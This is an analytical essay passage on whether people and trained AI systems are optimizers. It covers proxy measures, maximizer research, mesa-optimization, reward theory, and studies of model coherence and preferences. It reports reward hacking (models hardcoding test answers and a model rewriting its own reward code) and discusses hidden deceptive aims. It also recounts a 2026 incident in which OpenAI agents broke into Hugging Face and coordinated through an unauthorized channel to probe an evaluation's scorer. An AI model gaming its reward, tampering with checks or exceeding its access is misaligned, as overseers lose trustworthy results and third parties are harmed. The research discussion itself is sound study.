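The economists David Card and Laura Giuliano studied a modern case of this in a large American school district, where teachers and parents had been putting children forward for the gifted programme. The district then gave every second-grader a short screening test, without changing the standard for admission, and many more poor, black and Hispanic children got in. The standardized test revealed that teachers and parents, who had the most local knowledge, had been overlooking children who qualified. The proxy stayed under control because no teacher had to start believing that test scores were the purpose of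 education.

Nguyen grants that measures let strangers work together. He once joined a campaign to protect the humanities at his university, and the group agreed to press for 5 per cent more posts and a 20 per cent increase in the representation of people of colour. He would also have liked more creative work from new colleagues, but a changing set of representatives couldn't have tracked creativity over the years. Shared targets can take over a member's own values, even if she helped to write the targets. Nguyen calls this "value swamping". He recommends using large-scale measures for large-scale work, such as vaccination or cutting carbon emissions, and keeping them out of choices about music or family life.

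Measures can also improve results, but this is harder to show than it sounds. The review *everything is a nail, or at least it ought to be*, about Recht's history of optimization, *The Irrational Decision*, explains that once people have fixed a measure of success, anything other than what the optimizer recommends is worse by definition. A rising score therefore can't show that things have improved unless the score is itself what people care about or someone checks it against something else.

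The death rate after heart surgery is a measure close to what people care about. New York State began publishing hospitals' death rates for bypass operations around 1990, adjusted for how ill the patients were, and the adjusted rate fell by 41 per cent between 1989 and 1992. Some of that was probably real improvement. But the economist David Dranove and colleagues later found signs of harm that the published rates alone did not show. Publishing death rates in New York and Pennsylvania appears to have led surgeons and hospitals to avoid the sickest heart patients, who did worse as a result.

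### People who look for the best anyway

Some people seem to look for the best option even without a ranking to prompt them. Schwartz, Ward and colleagues (2002), in *Maximizing Versus Satisficing*, tried to measure this tendency. They wrote 33 statements about it, kept 13, and asked people to rate their agreement with each from 1 to 7. The statements cover things like checking other radio stations, writing several drafts of a letter and having high standards. The 1,747 participants included students, nurses, travellers at a railway station and people waiting for jury duty. High scorers tended to be less happy, less optimistic and less satisfied with life, and more prone to depression and regret.

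In *Doing Better but Feeling Worse* (2006), Iyengar, Wells and Schwartz asked whether high scorers at least get better results. They recruited 548 students at 11 American colleges in autumn 2001, as the students began looking for jobs, and surveyed them again in February and May. The table splits the students at the middle score.

| Average | Higher scorers | Lower scorers |
|---|---|---|
| Starting salary | $44,515 | $37,085 |
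| Satisfaction with the job accepted (1–9) | 7.02 | 7.58 |
| Negative feelings in autumn (1–9) | 5.54 | 4.81 |
| Negative feelings in May (1–9) | 4.50 | 3.91 |
| Reliance on outside sources (1–9) | 5.02 | 4.65 |

The higher scorers earned 20 per cent more, and the link with salary held after adjusting for sex, age, subject, grades and the college's rank. They didn't get significantly more interviews or offers. They were modestly less satisfied with their jobs, by about a third of a standard deviation. The salary analysis seems to include only about 130 of the 548 students, because many dropped out or hadn't accepted a job by May. The study also can't show that looking for the best caused either result. People who care a lot about money might both score high and pick better-paid work, and unhappiness might make people keep looking.

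Later researchers have mostly doubted the scale, which mixes wanting the best, searching through everything and finding decisions difficult. One of its statements, about fantasizing about a different life, also correlated with the statements meant to measure regret, so some of the link with regret may come from the wording. Researchers using a rival scale found no link between maximizing and lower life satisfaction. Schwartz himself later co-wrote *On the meaning and measurement of maximization*, which treats difficulty and regret as causes or results of maximizing instead of parts of it. In *When Choice Is A Double-Edged Sword*, Cheek and Ward (2019) found that the goal of choosing the best correlated with good experiences of choice, while the strategy of searching through alternatives correlated with bad ones.

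This affects what we can learn about optimizing from the scale. When the tenant counted what she gave up for each viewing, her best plan was to take the first flat above a threshold. Someone who keeps changing radio stations and misses most of the songs is looking for the best, but by that calculation she is searching badly.

### A mode or a disposition

The questionnaires give little sign that people are optimizers by disposition and that scores only redirect them. If that were so, most people should look for the best even when no one supplies a score. On a scale from 1 to 9, the men in the job study averaged 5.48 and the women 5.10. In a national sample of nearly 8,000 adults that Iyengar and colleagues cite for comparison, men averaged 4.9 and women 4.77, just below the midpoint. Answers about radio stations are a rough guide to how people choose careers, but they suggest that the tendency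 to look for the best varies from person to person and isn't especially strong in most.

The evidence on law students supports the same conclusion. According to Espeland and Sauder, many earlier applicants were still finding out what they wanted, so they had no objective for the ranking to redirect. Later applicants could optimize with hardly any effort by choosing the highest-ranked school that would admit them, because the ranking supplied both an objective and most of the comparisons between schools. Some applicants had probably always chased prestige, and the magazine merely printed the order they already followed. But that explains less well why schools with unusual missions lost applicants so quickly once the ranking was published.

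Some people seem readier than others to adopt a score as their goal. One of the habits on Schwartz's scale is liking ranked lists. In the job study, higher scorers relied more on outside sources, including lists of top companies and comparison with their peers, and this reliance statistically accounted for part of their higher pay. A graduate who wants the best job still has to decide which job is best, and she can do that quickly by looking at salaries or a published list.

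So the evidence favours the view that optimizing is a mode most people enter when they have a clear score, though a minority go looking for one. We can check this by looking at what people do when the score goes away. Go players put the stones away and think about something else. Nguyen gave up the philosophy rankings and did not replace them with another list. A graduate who stopped reading one table of top employers and immediately searched for another would be better evidence that optimizing is a disposition, but none of these studies followed people for long enough to see how common that is.

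## Being made by optimization without being an optimizer

Unlike the applicants who chased law school rankings, a sunflower doesn't know of any score, although natural selection shaped it by something like one, the number of offspring its ancestors left. Natural selection also shaped people, and engineers make AI systems by a different process that also selects on a score. Knowing that people and AI systems were made in these ways isn't enough to tell us what they pursue.

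### Executing adaptations

Suppose that one person in a thousand in some ancient population has a taste for sweet fruit. Children inherit it, and the fruit keeps people alive often enough that those with the taste leave 10 per cent more surviving children than everyone else. After 100 generations, the ratio of people with the taste to people without it has grown by a factor of 1.1¹⁰⁰, or nearly 14,000, and about 93 per cent of the population has it. These people eat fruit because it is sweet, and none of them has to count descendants for the taste to spread.

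In a supermarket, the taste for sugar leads people to fizzy drinks, which don't help them survive. Contraception is a clearer example. For most of human history, sexual desire reliably led to children, but a couple can now satisfy it for decades without having any. Someone whose aim was to have descendants would have little use for the pill, except to time births.

Tooby and Cosmides (1992), in *The Psychological Foundations of Culture*, say that organisms are best thought of as "adaptation-executers" rather than as maximizers of fitness. An adaptation is a mechanism, such as the eye, that selection produced because it helped ancestors or their relatives, who carry many of the same genes, to reproduce. These mechanisms and a person's surroundings cause what she does. Selection acted on earlier generations and can't adjust her behaviour at the moment she chooses. When a woman salts her eggs,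 Tooby and Cosmides ask what mechanism makes her like salt and how it suited the body's needs when salt was harder to get, rather than how salting the eggs increases her fitness.

They accept that some inherited mechanisms probably seek specific goals, such as staying warm or protecting a baby. They think it is probably impossible to give any computational system the goal of having as many offspring as possible. That seems too strong, since a person can adopt this goal and plan for it. It would be much harder to build a mechanism that could predict, from experience alone, which of today's acts will lead to more grandchildren.

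Two years earlier, *The Past Explains the Present* (1990) had blamed the opposite view on confusing two levels. Evolution involves feedback that looks like goal-seeking, and some parts of the mind really do seek goals, so it is easy to treat evolution's "goal" as the organism's. The paper quotes the biologist Robin Dunbar, who suggested that the variety of social life within a species might follow from one deep rule, such as "Maximize the number of offspring you rear to maturity". It allows that describing animals this way can be a useful shortcut. Foraging animals, for example, do roughly follow a formula for when to leave one patch of food for the next. But researchers still have to find the mechanism that explains the fit, and the fit will last only as long as the present resembles the past.

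Executing adaptations is compatible with maximizing something, just as a chess program only executes instructions but still searches for the best move. The argument therefore also depends on the claim that the inherited mechanisms aren't directed at fitness.

In *Humans aren't fitness maximizers*, Nate Soares (2022) uses imaginary offers to test whether people maximize genetic fitness. One offer is to replace your enjoyment of beautiful scenery with a module that does its evolutionary job better. Another is to kill you and use your atoms to build whatever would best spread your genes. Most people would be appalled by the second offer, which would delight a fitness maximizer.

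Shoshannah Tekofsky disagreed in the comments. She knows people who base all their major decisions on the number and quality of their children. She also argued that people are mediocre maximizers whose surroundings have changed too fast. Contraception now favours people who want children for their own sake, so selection should strengthen that desire over the next few generations. Ben Pace replied that a woman who maximized her fitness would eagerly have thousands of children by paying surrogates to carry them. Tekofsky answered that public backlash might make this a bad strategy.

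Her answer is reasonable, because someone with a goal may have good reasons not to take an obvious route to it, but it works less well against Rob Bensinger's example. He asked whether parents might get more descendants by having many poor children with few options, and observed that a maximizer wouldn't be revolted by this strategy. Tekofsky's prediction about later generations may also be right, but it concerns what selection could still produce.

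### What a training step does

Engineers who train a neural network write their score down. It is usually a loss, which is a number that goes up as the network's answers get worse. The smallest possible model has one parameter, w, and turns an input x into the answer w × x. Suppose the only training example has an input of 2 and a right answer of 6, and the loss is the squared error:

*loss = (w × 2 − 6)²*

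Training by gradient descent then goes like this:

1. The training program starts with w at 1. The model answers 2, and the loss is 16.
2. The program calculates the slope, which is 2 × 2 × (2 − 6) = −16. The minus sign means that a higher w would lower the loss.
3. The program moves w in that direction by a fraction of the slope, say a tenth, to 2.6. The model now answers 5.2, and the loss is 0.64.
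4. The program repeats the calculation and moves w to 2.92. The model answers 5.84, and the loss is about 0.03.

If the engineers stop there, their finished model is "multiply by 2.92". The right answer, the squaring and the slope were all in the training program, not in the model, and the model would keep giving the same answers if somebody deleted that program.

A large language model has billions of parameters, and in the first stage of training its loss measures how badly it predicts the next piece of a text, but gradient descent still does the optimizing. The network could nevertheless come to contain a search, or even something like its own loss. Gradient descent keeps changes that lower the loss, and on some tasks a procedure that compares options might lower it a great deal, though training doesn't require one.

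In a 2019 paper, Hubinger and colleagues examined the possibility that a trained network is itself an optimizer. They call the training process the base optimizer and the score it optimizes the base objective. If the trained network runs its own search, they call it a mesa-optimizer and the objective of that search the mesa-objective. The two objectives can agree on every training example and still differ on later inputs.

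Alex Turner's *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) describes an agent that gets a reward if and only if it reaches a goal, which is the only red object around. Training therefore favours reaching red things as much as it favours reaching the goal. If someone then puts a red chair in one room and a blue goal in another, we can't predict from the training record which one the agent will go to.

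Learned optimizers were largely theoretical in 2019. Language models now often write out several approaches to a problem and compare them before they answer, which looks a lot like an optimization process. But the written comparison may not be what produces the answer. *Agency and Architectural Limits* (Sarma, 2026), a preprint on whether norms can govern AI systems, cites experiments in which the framing of a question influenced models' answers and the models wrote convincing reasoning for them. So the text alone can't establish that a model found its answer by searching, though it is some evidence that models can search.

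### Reward as a cause and reward as a goal

In reinforcement learning, the training score is a reward. Turner argues that it's usually a mistake to say the trained program is trying to get this reward, because reward changes how an agent behaves without necessarily becoming the agent's goal.

Take a robot that either picks up a piece of litter or ignores it. A single number, z, sets the probability p that it picks the litter up:

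*p = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)*

Each time it does so, a common training rule changes z by

*step size × reward × (1 − p)*

Suppose z starts at 0, so p, the probability that the robot picks up litter, is 50 per cent, and suppose the step size and the reward are both 1. The first reward raises z to 0.5 and p to about 62 per cent. The second raises z to about 0.88 and p to about 71 per cent. The training program uses the reward to calculate how far to move z, but the robot needs only z to choose and need not contain any representation of reward.

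Turner describes this as reward "chiseling" patterns of thought into an agent. In his example, a man eats pizza with friends, and the taste strengthens the thoughts and decisions that led to it, such as noticing that the pizza shop was nearby. It strengthens thoughts about reward only if he was having them.

Turner argues that training can select for agents that get a lot of reward without producing agents that seek reward, just as evolution selected for fitness without producing fitness maximizers. He adds that training selects just as strongly for whatever goes along with reward, like the red object. An agent that already cares about putting litter in bins also has a reason not to press its own reward button, since pressing it might train the agent to care about the button instead.

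Turner's test for a reward optimizer is whether it reliably chooses reward without finishing the task over finishing the task without reward. People don't clearly pass or fail this test. In a footnote, Turner guesses that most people would rather have the pleasure of pizza without the pizza than the pizza without the pleasure. But he thinks people usually care about such feelings only weakly, and that reward is rarely anyone's main motive.

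Turner later added a note that the essay addresses methods that adjust an agent's tendencies directly, as the litter rule does. Other methods train a program to predict reward and to choose the action with the highest predicted reward. Such a program does use something like the training score when it acts, so the argument is weaker for these methods. People probably make some choices this way too.

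Later evidence has helped both sides. When a programmer asks a language model for code that passes a set of tests, the model sometimes just writes in the answers to those tests. People call this reward hacking, but it doesn't show that the model is pursuing reward, because a model that had learned to make tests pass would do the same whether or not it pursued reward. A stricter experiment gives the model access to the code that calculates its reward. Researchers at Anthropic did this in 2024, after training a model on a series of tasks that it could cheat on. The model rewrote the code in only a tiny fraction of about 33,000 trials. That low rate supports Turner, but the fact that it happened at all is some evidence for the other side.

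However, language models are trained on a lot of text about reward before reinforcement learning begins, so they may already have thoughts about reward that reinforcement learning could strengthen. Turner said in the essay that he hadn't analysed this case. He has since given up one of his arguments because of it and now thinks reward-seeking is more likely than he did in 2022, though he still doesn't expect training to produce it by default.

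Designers can also reward the wrong thing from the start, as in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, where the reward includes points for a means to the goal. Suppose the people who rate a model's answers prefer confident ones because confident people usually know what they are talking about. Training then favours confidence whether or not the model knows the answer. Sugar is a similar case from nature, since eating it is a means of staying alive but is just as pleasurable when it no longer helps.

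### Working out an answer or having one ready

Beren Millidge's *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization* divides optimizers by what they do when a new problem comes up. A direct optimizer searches afresh. For each situation x, it looks for

*the option a with the highest score(a, x)*

An amortized optimizer does its expensive work beforehand. Training adjusts a set of parameters, φ, until a function f gives good answers across many past situations. When a new one comes up, the system simply returns

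*f(x; φ)*

The word "amortized" comes from accounting, where amortizing a cost means spreading it over time. Our tenant is a direct optimizer if she works out the total cost of thirty flats and takes the cheapest. A letting agent who has placed hundreds of people like her might name the same flat at a glance.

They will differ when the objective changes. If her employer lets her work from home, she can take travel out of her formula and get a new answer that afternoon. The agent, going by his hunch, may keep suggesting flats near the station until he has placed some people who work from home. Similarly, researchers can study a mind or a program they can't see into by changing what counts as a good result and seeing how quickly its choices change.

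Millidge thinks people combine the two methods, mostly relying on answers they have already learned and searching only when a problem requires it. The fire officers fit this view well because they seldom compared options, though testing an idea in imagination is itself a short search. "Mostly" is a reasonable guess that allows for cases like the tenant's spreadsheet, but nobody has measured what share of human decisions each method accounts for.

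AlphaZero, the program that learned Go from wins and losses, also combines them. Its network immediately suggests promising moves, its search looks further ahead, and the training program uses the search results to improve the network. Programmers wrote the search, so training didn't produce an optimizer by accident. A language model produces its next word more like the letting agent naming a flat, though that doesn't rule out some searching inside the network.

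### Where the comparison with people breaks down

Optimization produced both people and language models, but neither necessarily pursues the score that shaped it. They differ in several ways that affect how much we can learn about one from the other.

| | People | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| What the score selected | Genes, which build a brain that learns | Parameters, which produce the answers |
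| How often it acted | Over generations | At every training step |
| What happens afterwards | People learn for the rest of their lives | The parameters usually stay fixed in use |
| Concern for approval | Possibly built in | Possibly copied from human writing |

Quintin Pope, whose conversations with Turner helped to produce the essay on reward, based an objection on the first difference. In a comment on Soares's post, he argued that we can learn very little from evolution about how an AI system would form its values. Evolution could change only the genes that set up a brain's learning and rewards, and couldn't directly edit what a person came to value. Our ancestors also had no concept of genetic fitness, so evolution had no way to favour wiring that would make them value it. Pope compares this to landing a plane at a particular airport when all you can control is the shape of its fuselage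 at takeoff. Gradient descent, by contrast, adjusts the parameters that do the thinking, and the network will presumably have some concept of human values during training.

James Payor replied that gradient descent makes whatever small changes lower the loss, and is as blind as evolution to how they do so. It has no separate "values" module to adjust. He said that a model trained to continue texts is hard to retrain to fill gaps in the middle of them, though a model trained to do this from the start learns it easily. That may mean that further training doesn't reorganize what the model has already learned. He also thought that our ancestors did have relevant concepts, such as having many descendants or a powerful family.

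Pope answered that people do tend to value these very things more than fitness itself. Effects on fitness also take so long to appear that a brain could hardly learn which acts caused them. He has pointed out elsewhere that a modern person starts with a fresh brain and grows up in modern surroundings, so her fondness for ice cream resembles the result of a new training run more than the behaviour of an already trained model in an unfamiliar environment.

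Pope's objection seriously weakens predictions based on evolution. We can't infer from the existence of contraception how far a trained model's behaviour will drift from its training objective, or whether it will drift at all. But Turner needed evolution only as a counterexample to the rule that selecting for something produces a thing that pursues it, and one counterexample is enough. The model that multiplies by 2.92 is another, produced by gradient descent instead of evolution. Payor is right that working directly on the parameters doesn't guarantee control over what they end up doing.

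People are harder to describe as pursuing a fixed objective because they keep learning. Even dinner slightly changes the man in the pizza shop. A language model's parameters normally don't change while people use it, although it can respond to what they tell it during a conversation and its developers can train it again later. A goal found in a trained model should therefore be more stable than a person's, at least until the next round of training. But fixed parameters also make the model less able to correct itself when the world changes.

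Steven Byrnes, in *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions, and vice-versa*, adds a difference in what people find rewarding: he thinks the human brain has an inborn "Approval Reward". It makes you feel good when someone who is with you and paying attention to you seems pleased, and bad when they seem displeased. It then spreads to cases where you only imagine what they would think. He says it probably fires thousands of times a day for most people.

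Byrnes gives the example of someone saving for a car that she can't buy for three months. On his account, she feels proud of her plan now and may be telling her friends about it, so she isn't just putting up with something unpleasant for a later reward. Approval Reward can also make people want to have different desires, as when a student who hates homework wishes he liked it. Byrnes argues that in an ordinary maximizer, by contrast, wanting something normally makes it useful to keep wanting it.

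He doesn't think secretly pressing a reward button whenever a robot follows a rule would have the same result. That would teach the robot something closer to wanting people to notice it following rules. The human version responds to a person's own thoughts as well as her outward behaviour, and he says nobody yet knows how to program it. Agents trained by reinforcement learning would therefore lack it unless someone deliberately put it in. Language models are different because they learn from human writing, and they show some of the behaviour he associates with Approval Reward. He takes no side on whether that behaviour would last in more powerful models, partly because he doesn't expect language models to lead to human-level AI.

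If Byrnes is right, concern for approval is one more adaptation that people execute without aiming at fitness. It would also help explain why they so readily adopt the goals of the people around them. But the brain circuit behind it is his hypothesis, and the theory is very flexible. If the woman saving for a car tells nobody, Byrnes can say that she imagines telling someone. To test the theory, researchers would need to measure the approval signal independently of the behaviour they wanted to explain.

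### A claim that only people can stop

Sarma draws a much sharper line between people and machines. The argument concerns language models whose developers train them with human feedback, using a score fitted to people's rankings of answers. It goes roughly like this:

1. A system that norms can govern must treat some limits as ones it won't trade away for anything.
2. It must also be able to stop when it is about to cross one, and to stop because crossing is forbidden rather than because stopping scores higher.
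3. Training with human feedback squeezes accuracy, politeness, safety and everything else into one score, so each can be traded for the others.
4. In use, the model always puts out whatever scores highest.
5. So norms can't govern it, however large or capable it becomes.

People also optimize, for money or status, and Sarma considers whether the argument would rule them out too. The answer comes from Tooby and Cosmides, who argue that evolution shaped people by selecting for fitness, but the mechanisms it produced execute adaptations, each working in its own way rather than tracking fitness from moment to moment. An executive maximizing her earnings can therefore stop at a moral limit, whether or not she does.

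The third step is right about gradient-based training. The argument fails at the fourth, which treats the training objective as the goal of the finished model. In ordinary use, a language model calculates a probability for each possible next word or part of a word, and a program picks one. No part of this process has to calculate the reward. Sarma acknowledges that the program may pick at random according to the probabilities, but still describes the output as the result of maximizing reward.

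Even a program that always takes the most likely next word may not find the most likely answer. Suppose the first word is "Yes" with probability 0.6 and "No" with probability 0.4. The most likely word after "Yes" has probability 0.5, and the most likely word after "No" has probability 0.9. The program starts with "Yes" and produces a two-word answer with probability 0.30, even though an answer starting with "No" has probability 0.36. Some systems generate several answers and use a scoring model to pick the best, and for them the fourth step is closer to the truth.

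So Sarma's exemption for people seems to cover language models too. Training selected their parameters by a score, and the parameters now produce answers by whatever logic they contain. The way a language model was made therefore can't settle the question by itself, though this doesn't make the model an agent or show that it understands a norm.

The argument also only partly holds for a system that really does maximize a single number. In Sarma's example, accuracy is worth 100, and the system gives it up as soon as it can gain 101 in user satisfaction. But if satisfaction can never add more than 50, the system will never make that trade. Grietzer's rule protected the reporter's honesty with a similar cap. The protection is weaker under risk, because a 10 per cent chance of losing 100 is an average loss of only 10, which a gain of 50 in satisfaction would outweigh. Sarma is therefore right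 that a maximizer of expected score may risk crossing a limit that it would never cross outright.

Sarma cites familiar model failures as evidence. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a 2023 court case, lawyers filed a brief citing cases that ChatGPT had invented and, when asked, had said were real. Models also flatter users and write reasoning that doesn't support their answers. These are good reasons to check a model's work, which is the preprint's main practical advice. But people flatter and rationalize too. When a person fails to stop, Sarma says the person had the capacity to stop and didn't use it, but treats the same failure in a model as evidence that it lacks the capacity. Behaviour can't support that distinction unless we already accept it on other grounds.

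Sarma also argues that if a system had to use reasoning to detect that its own reasoning had gone wrong, it would need a second monitor to check the first, and so on without end. Something must therefore interrupt it directly, as pain makes a hand jump back from a hot stove. The commander who pulled his crew out of a burning house without knowing why may have had an alarm like this. But Sarma compares the alarm to a watchdog timer, a device that restarts a computer when its software hangs, and engineers build those all the time. According to the preprint, a filter added from outside only manages a system, while a real alarm has to be part of it. That distinction is reasonable, but it doesn't explain why training could never produce such an alarm inside a network.

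The preprint's strongest claim covers only systems in which maximizing an objective determines every step. Sarma treats it as an open, empirical question whether a system that adds other components to an optimizing core could have a genuine alarm. The question is also open for language models, because the preprint doesn't establish that an ordinary language model in use maximizes anything at every step. An experimenter could give a model a limit, offer steadily better reasons to cross it, and record whether and when the model crosses it. She would have to run the same test on people before concluding that only people can stop.

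## What can be compared between a person and a trained system

Comparisons between people and trained systems usually concern coherence, which is how consistently someone or something acts, or performance, which is how well it does at a task. Researchers have to define each before they can measure it. For example, an experimenter testing whether people and a language model stop at a limit would first have to decide what counts as stopping.

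### Mistakes that repeat and mistakes that vary

A driver who turns left at the same junction every day, when she should turn right, probably has the wrong destination in mind. If she turns left on some days and right on others, she is more likely just confused. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, apply this idea to AI systems. They have a system attempt the same task many times and split its error into two parts:

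*error = bias² + variance*

Bias is the distance between the system's average answer and the right one, and variance is how widely its answers scatter around their average. They call the share of the error that comes from variance error-incoherence:

*error-incoherence = variance ÷ error*

If the right answer to a multiple-choice question with four options is A, it can be written as 1, 0, 0, 0. Each attempt gets a 1 for the option it picks and a 0 for the other three, and its error is the sum of the squared differences from the right answer. A correct attempt has an error of 0 and a wrong one has an error of 2.

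| What a model answers over many attempts | Average error | From bias | From variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always B | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| A, B, C and D equally often | 1.5 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| A nine times in ten, otherwise B | 0.2 | 0.02 | 0.18 | 0.9 |

The most accurate of these models has the highest error-incoherence because its few mistakes differ from its usual behavior. Error-incoherence depends on the make-up of the errors rather than their number, so it can rise while a system improves.

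Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 models in the summer of 2025, with at least 30 attempts at each question. The tasks were multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge, 500 real software problems, and questions about AI safety. Sonnet 4 switched between two answers on almost every attempt when asked about being disconnected, but the researchers chose that example because it was one of the most variable.

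The researchers' most robust finding is that error-incoherence rises as models reason for longer or take more actions. Harder questions take longer, which explains part of the rise. But when the researchers split the attempts at each question into a longer and a shorter half, the mistakes in the longer half were much less consistent, even though the two halves were about equally accurate.

For the software tasks, the researchers ran automatic tests on the code that each model wrote. On a single test, error-incoherence is the share of attempts that pass. A model that passes a test in 27 of 30 attempts has an error-incoherence of 0.9 on it, and one that passes in 3 of 30 has 0.1. So when error-incoherence rises on longer tasks, more of the failures are on tests that the model passes on other attempts. This is useful to know when deciding whether to let a model try again.

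Larger Qwen3 models' mistakes were more consistent than smaller models' on easy questions and less consistent on the hardest, though the second trend was noisy. Averaging ten answers reduced the variance to about a tenth of a single answer's, as statistical theory predicts. But averaging can't undo an action an agent has already taken, such as deleting the wrong file.

### Whether a language model is an optimizer at all

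Hägele and colleagues also claim that language models, before reinforcement learning, are "dynamical systems, but not optimizers". A dynamical system is anything whose present state determines what it does next, or at least the odds. A language model adds a word to a text, and the longer text affects the next word. Only a vanishingly small fraction of all possible dynamical systems optimize one fixed objective, so Hägele and colleagues argue that developers shouldn't expect to get an optimizer without considerable effort.

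To study this on a small scale, the researchers trained networks with about 47,000 to 5 million parameters to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a bowl-shaped surface. As the networks got larger, bias fell much faster than variance. The researchers interpreted this as the networks learning the right objective sooner than they learned to pursue it reliably.

The argument from rarity is weaker than it looks. A chess program is a dynamical system too, and it searches for the best move. Almost every other useful property, such as writing grammatical English, is just as rare among possible systems, and language models have acquired that one. Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, who co-wrote the paper, accepted this criticism and said it was his point, since developers have to work for all of these properties. So optimizing has to come from training, but the argument doesn't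 settle whether training has produced it. The claim also has a narrow scope, because developers now put most of the models people use through reinforcement learning. The small networks may also have reproduced an optimizer's steps without calculating any slopes, in which case they weren't optimizers in process either.

### What the critics dispute

Critics objected most strongly to the word "incoherence". In ordinary speech, an incoherent person contradicts herself or works against her own aims, and the share of error due to variance measures neither. One critic imagined a model with a tiny variance and a much smaller bias, which would count as almost wholly incoherent even though it was rarely wrong. A broken program that gives the same answer to every question would count as perfectly coherent.

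Sohl-Dickstein accepted the point about the broken program. He replied that the nearly perfect model would be good to have, because its occasional departures from what people wanted wouldn't add up to a goal. In their revised summary, Hägele and colleagues refer to incoherence in errors and present the work as one piece of evidence about how future systems might fail.

Other critics asked how more capable systems could be getting less coherent when AI companies are training them to stay on task for longer. Sohl-Dickstein answered that the companies are reducing the total error, which doesn't determine how the remaining error divides. That is right, but it also limits what the finding can predict. A system that completes a week-long project in 99 attempts out of 100 has acted consistently for a week 99 times, however incoherent the one failure was.

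The measure also requires a right answer, as the researchers acknowledge. Critics complained that this assumes away a system that deceives its developers to pursue its own aim. Sohl-Dickstein said that such a system would show up as bias, because it would consistently bring about a result nobody wanted. But the bias would appear only in a test where the system's aim affected its answers, and a hidden aim would have very little effect on answers to a science quiz.

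The paper's only direct comparison of AI systems with people is a survey of opinions. Four people listed 60 entities, including AI models, non-human organisms, well-known humans and institutions. Five other people ranked the entities by intelligence, and another six ranked them by coherence. Entities ranked as more intelligent tended to be ranked as less coherent.

But the question about coherence combined several ideas, including how well a single fixed utility function could explain an entity's behaviour and how far the entity avoided undermining itself. Someone who divides her time between a law practice, two children and a choir is harder to explain with one function than a thermostat, but she may not be undermining herself. The survey also had only eleven raters, so it is weak evidence about people and machines, and somewhat better evidence about how those raters use the word "coherent".

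### Choices that fit one ranking

Coherence can also mean that someone's choices between different things fit together. The experiments with Dutch adults and Californian students tested this. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) looked for the same kind of coherence in 23 language models. They wrote 500 short descriptions of states of the world, such as "You receive a pet parrot", and repeatedly asked each model which of two it would prefer, requiring it to answer "A" or "B". They asked about each pair in both orders and combined the answers.

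They then fitted a utility function that allows for some noise. Each outcome x has an average utility, μ, and a variance, σ², and the model's chance of choosing x over y is

*P(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) ÷ √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))*

where Φ is the function that turns a distance on the bell curve into a probability. If two outcomes have averages 1 apart and each has a variance of one half, the model should choose the better one about 84 per cent of the time.

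This function predicted the choices of larger models more accurately than those of smaller ones, and the larger models had fewer circular preferences. If a model chose between each pair at random, a quarter of all sets of three outcomes would form a circle, but in the largest models fewer than 1 per cent did. In open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60 per cent of the time. Some of the preferences were disturbing. For example, GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life.

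None of this contradicts *The Hot Mess of AI*. A woman can have consistent taste in restaurants and still get lost in a different way each time she drives to one. Mazeika and colleagues measured something like the consistency of a model's preferences, while Hägele and colleagues measured something like how much its errors vary from one attempt to the next.

The method has its own weaknesses, however. The format allows only "A" or "B" as an answer, with no option for having no preference, so it supplies some of the completeness that the researchers were looking for. If a model always picks the first option, its answers will split evenly once the researchers combine the two orders, and the analysis will treat that habit as indifference. The noise in the formula also makes the standard looser than the exact test applied to shoppers. *Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan, 2025) criticizes the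 related practice of using surveys to find out which culture's values a model shares, because researchers often don't check whether the results hold when the design changes. Mazeika and colleagues did run some robustness checks, but the warning applies to anyone who draws broad conclusions from one kind of question.

Preferences can also look coherent in one format and not in another. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) points out that Mazeika and colleagues mostly asked models what they would prefer instead of giving them real choices. It cites a 2026 study by Yamin and colleagues that examined what models choose and found only moderate coherence.

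In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) had models estimate what a person would pay for things. If a model estimates that our tenant would pay £1,200 for the near flat and £900 for the far one, it should also estimate that she would pay £300 to swap the far flat for the near one. They found that a single utility function couldn't faithfully summarize the models' answers. But those answers are guesses about somebody else's preferences, and a person whose own tastes are consistent might also guess inconsistently about her neighbour's.

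### Whether a stated preference changes the work

If a model's preferences work like a person's goals, the model should put more effort into its work when something it prefers depends on the result. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (Zhou and Ackerman, 2026) tested this with seven models. The study first repeated the forced-choice method, and the fitted utilities predicted 94.4 per cent of the choices not used in the fitting. The models then wrote essays, grant summaries, reports on technical failures and translations for an imaginary competition. The prompts came in pairs. In one prompt the sponsor promised to fund an outcome the model had ranked high, and in the other an outcome it had ranked low. Three other language models judged which piece of work was better without knowing which promise went with it.

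| What the researchers compared | How often the judges preferred the first |
|---|---|
| Outcome ranked high against outcome ranked low | 51.2% |
| Strong request for effort against ordinary request | 76.8% |
| "World-class" writer against "skilled" writer | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome against no outcome | 40.5% |

The preferred outcomes made no detectable difference, and the second row shows that the models could write better and that the judges could tell when they did. So a ranking that predicts a model's questionnaire answers may not affect how hard it works, which seriously weakens the suggestion by Mazeika and colleagues that models use their utilities to guide decisions.

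The test doesn't show that the preferences have no effect anywhere. The models did worse work when success would fund something plainly harmful, so the stated consequences can affect their work. They may also have treated the sponsor's promise as fiction. A conscientious human translator might do her best whatever the sponsor planned to fund. Nobody has given this test to people, so it can't yet show a difference between people and models.

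### An aim that lasted

Later events make it hard to regard AI failures as mostly random. In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. METR, a research organization that measures what AI systems can do, investigated and reported in August that the agents had coordinated through an unauthorized channel. It concluded that they seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the evaluation's scorer worked. Whatever went on inside them, enough agents pursued an unwanted aim for long enough to do something difficult.

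This is evidence against the view that advanced systems would fail only by blundering, if anyone took that from *The Hot Mess of AI*. It is weaker evidence against the paper itself, which warns that systems may coherently pursue badly chosen goals they were trained to pursue, and says researchers should therefore worry relatively more about reward hacking. A system trained heavily on scores might attend to an evaluation's scorer. One incident also can't establish what share of failures are consistent, because nobody writes reports on the thousands of agents that get stuck and give up.

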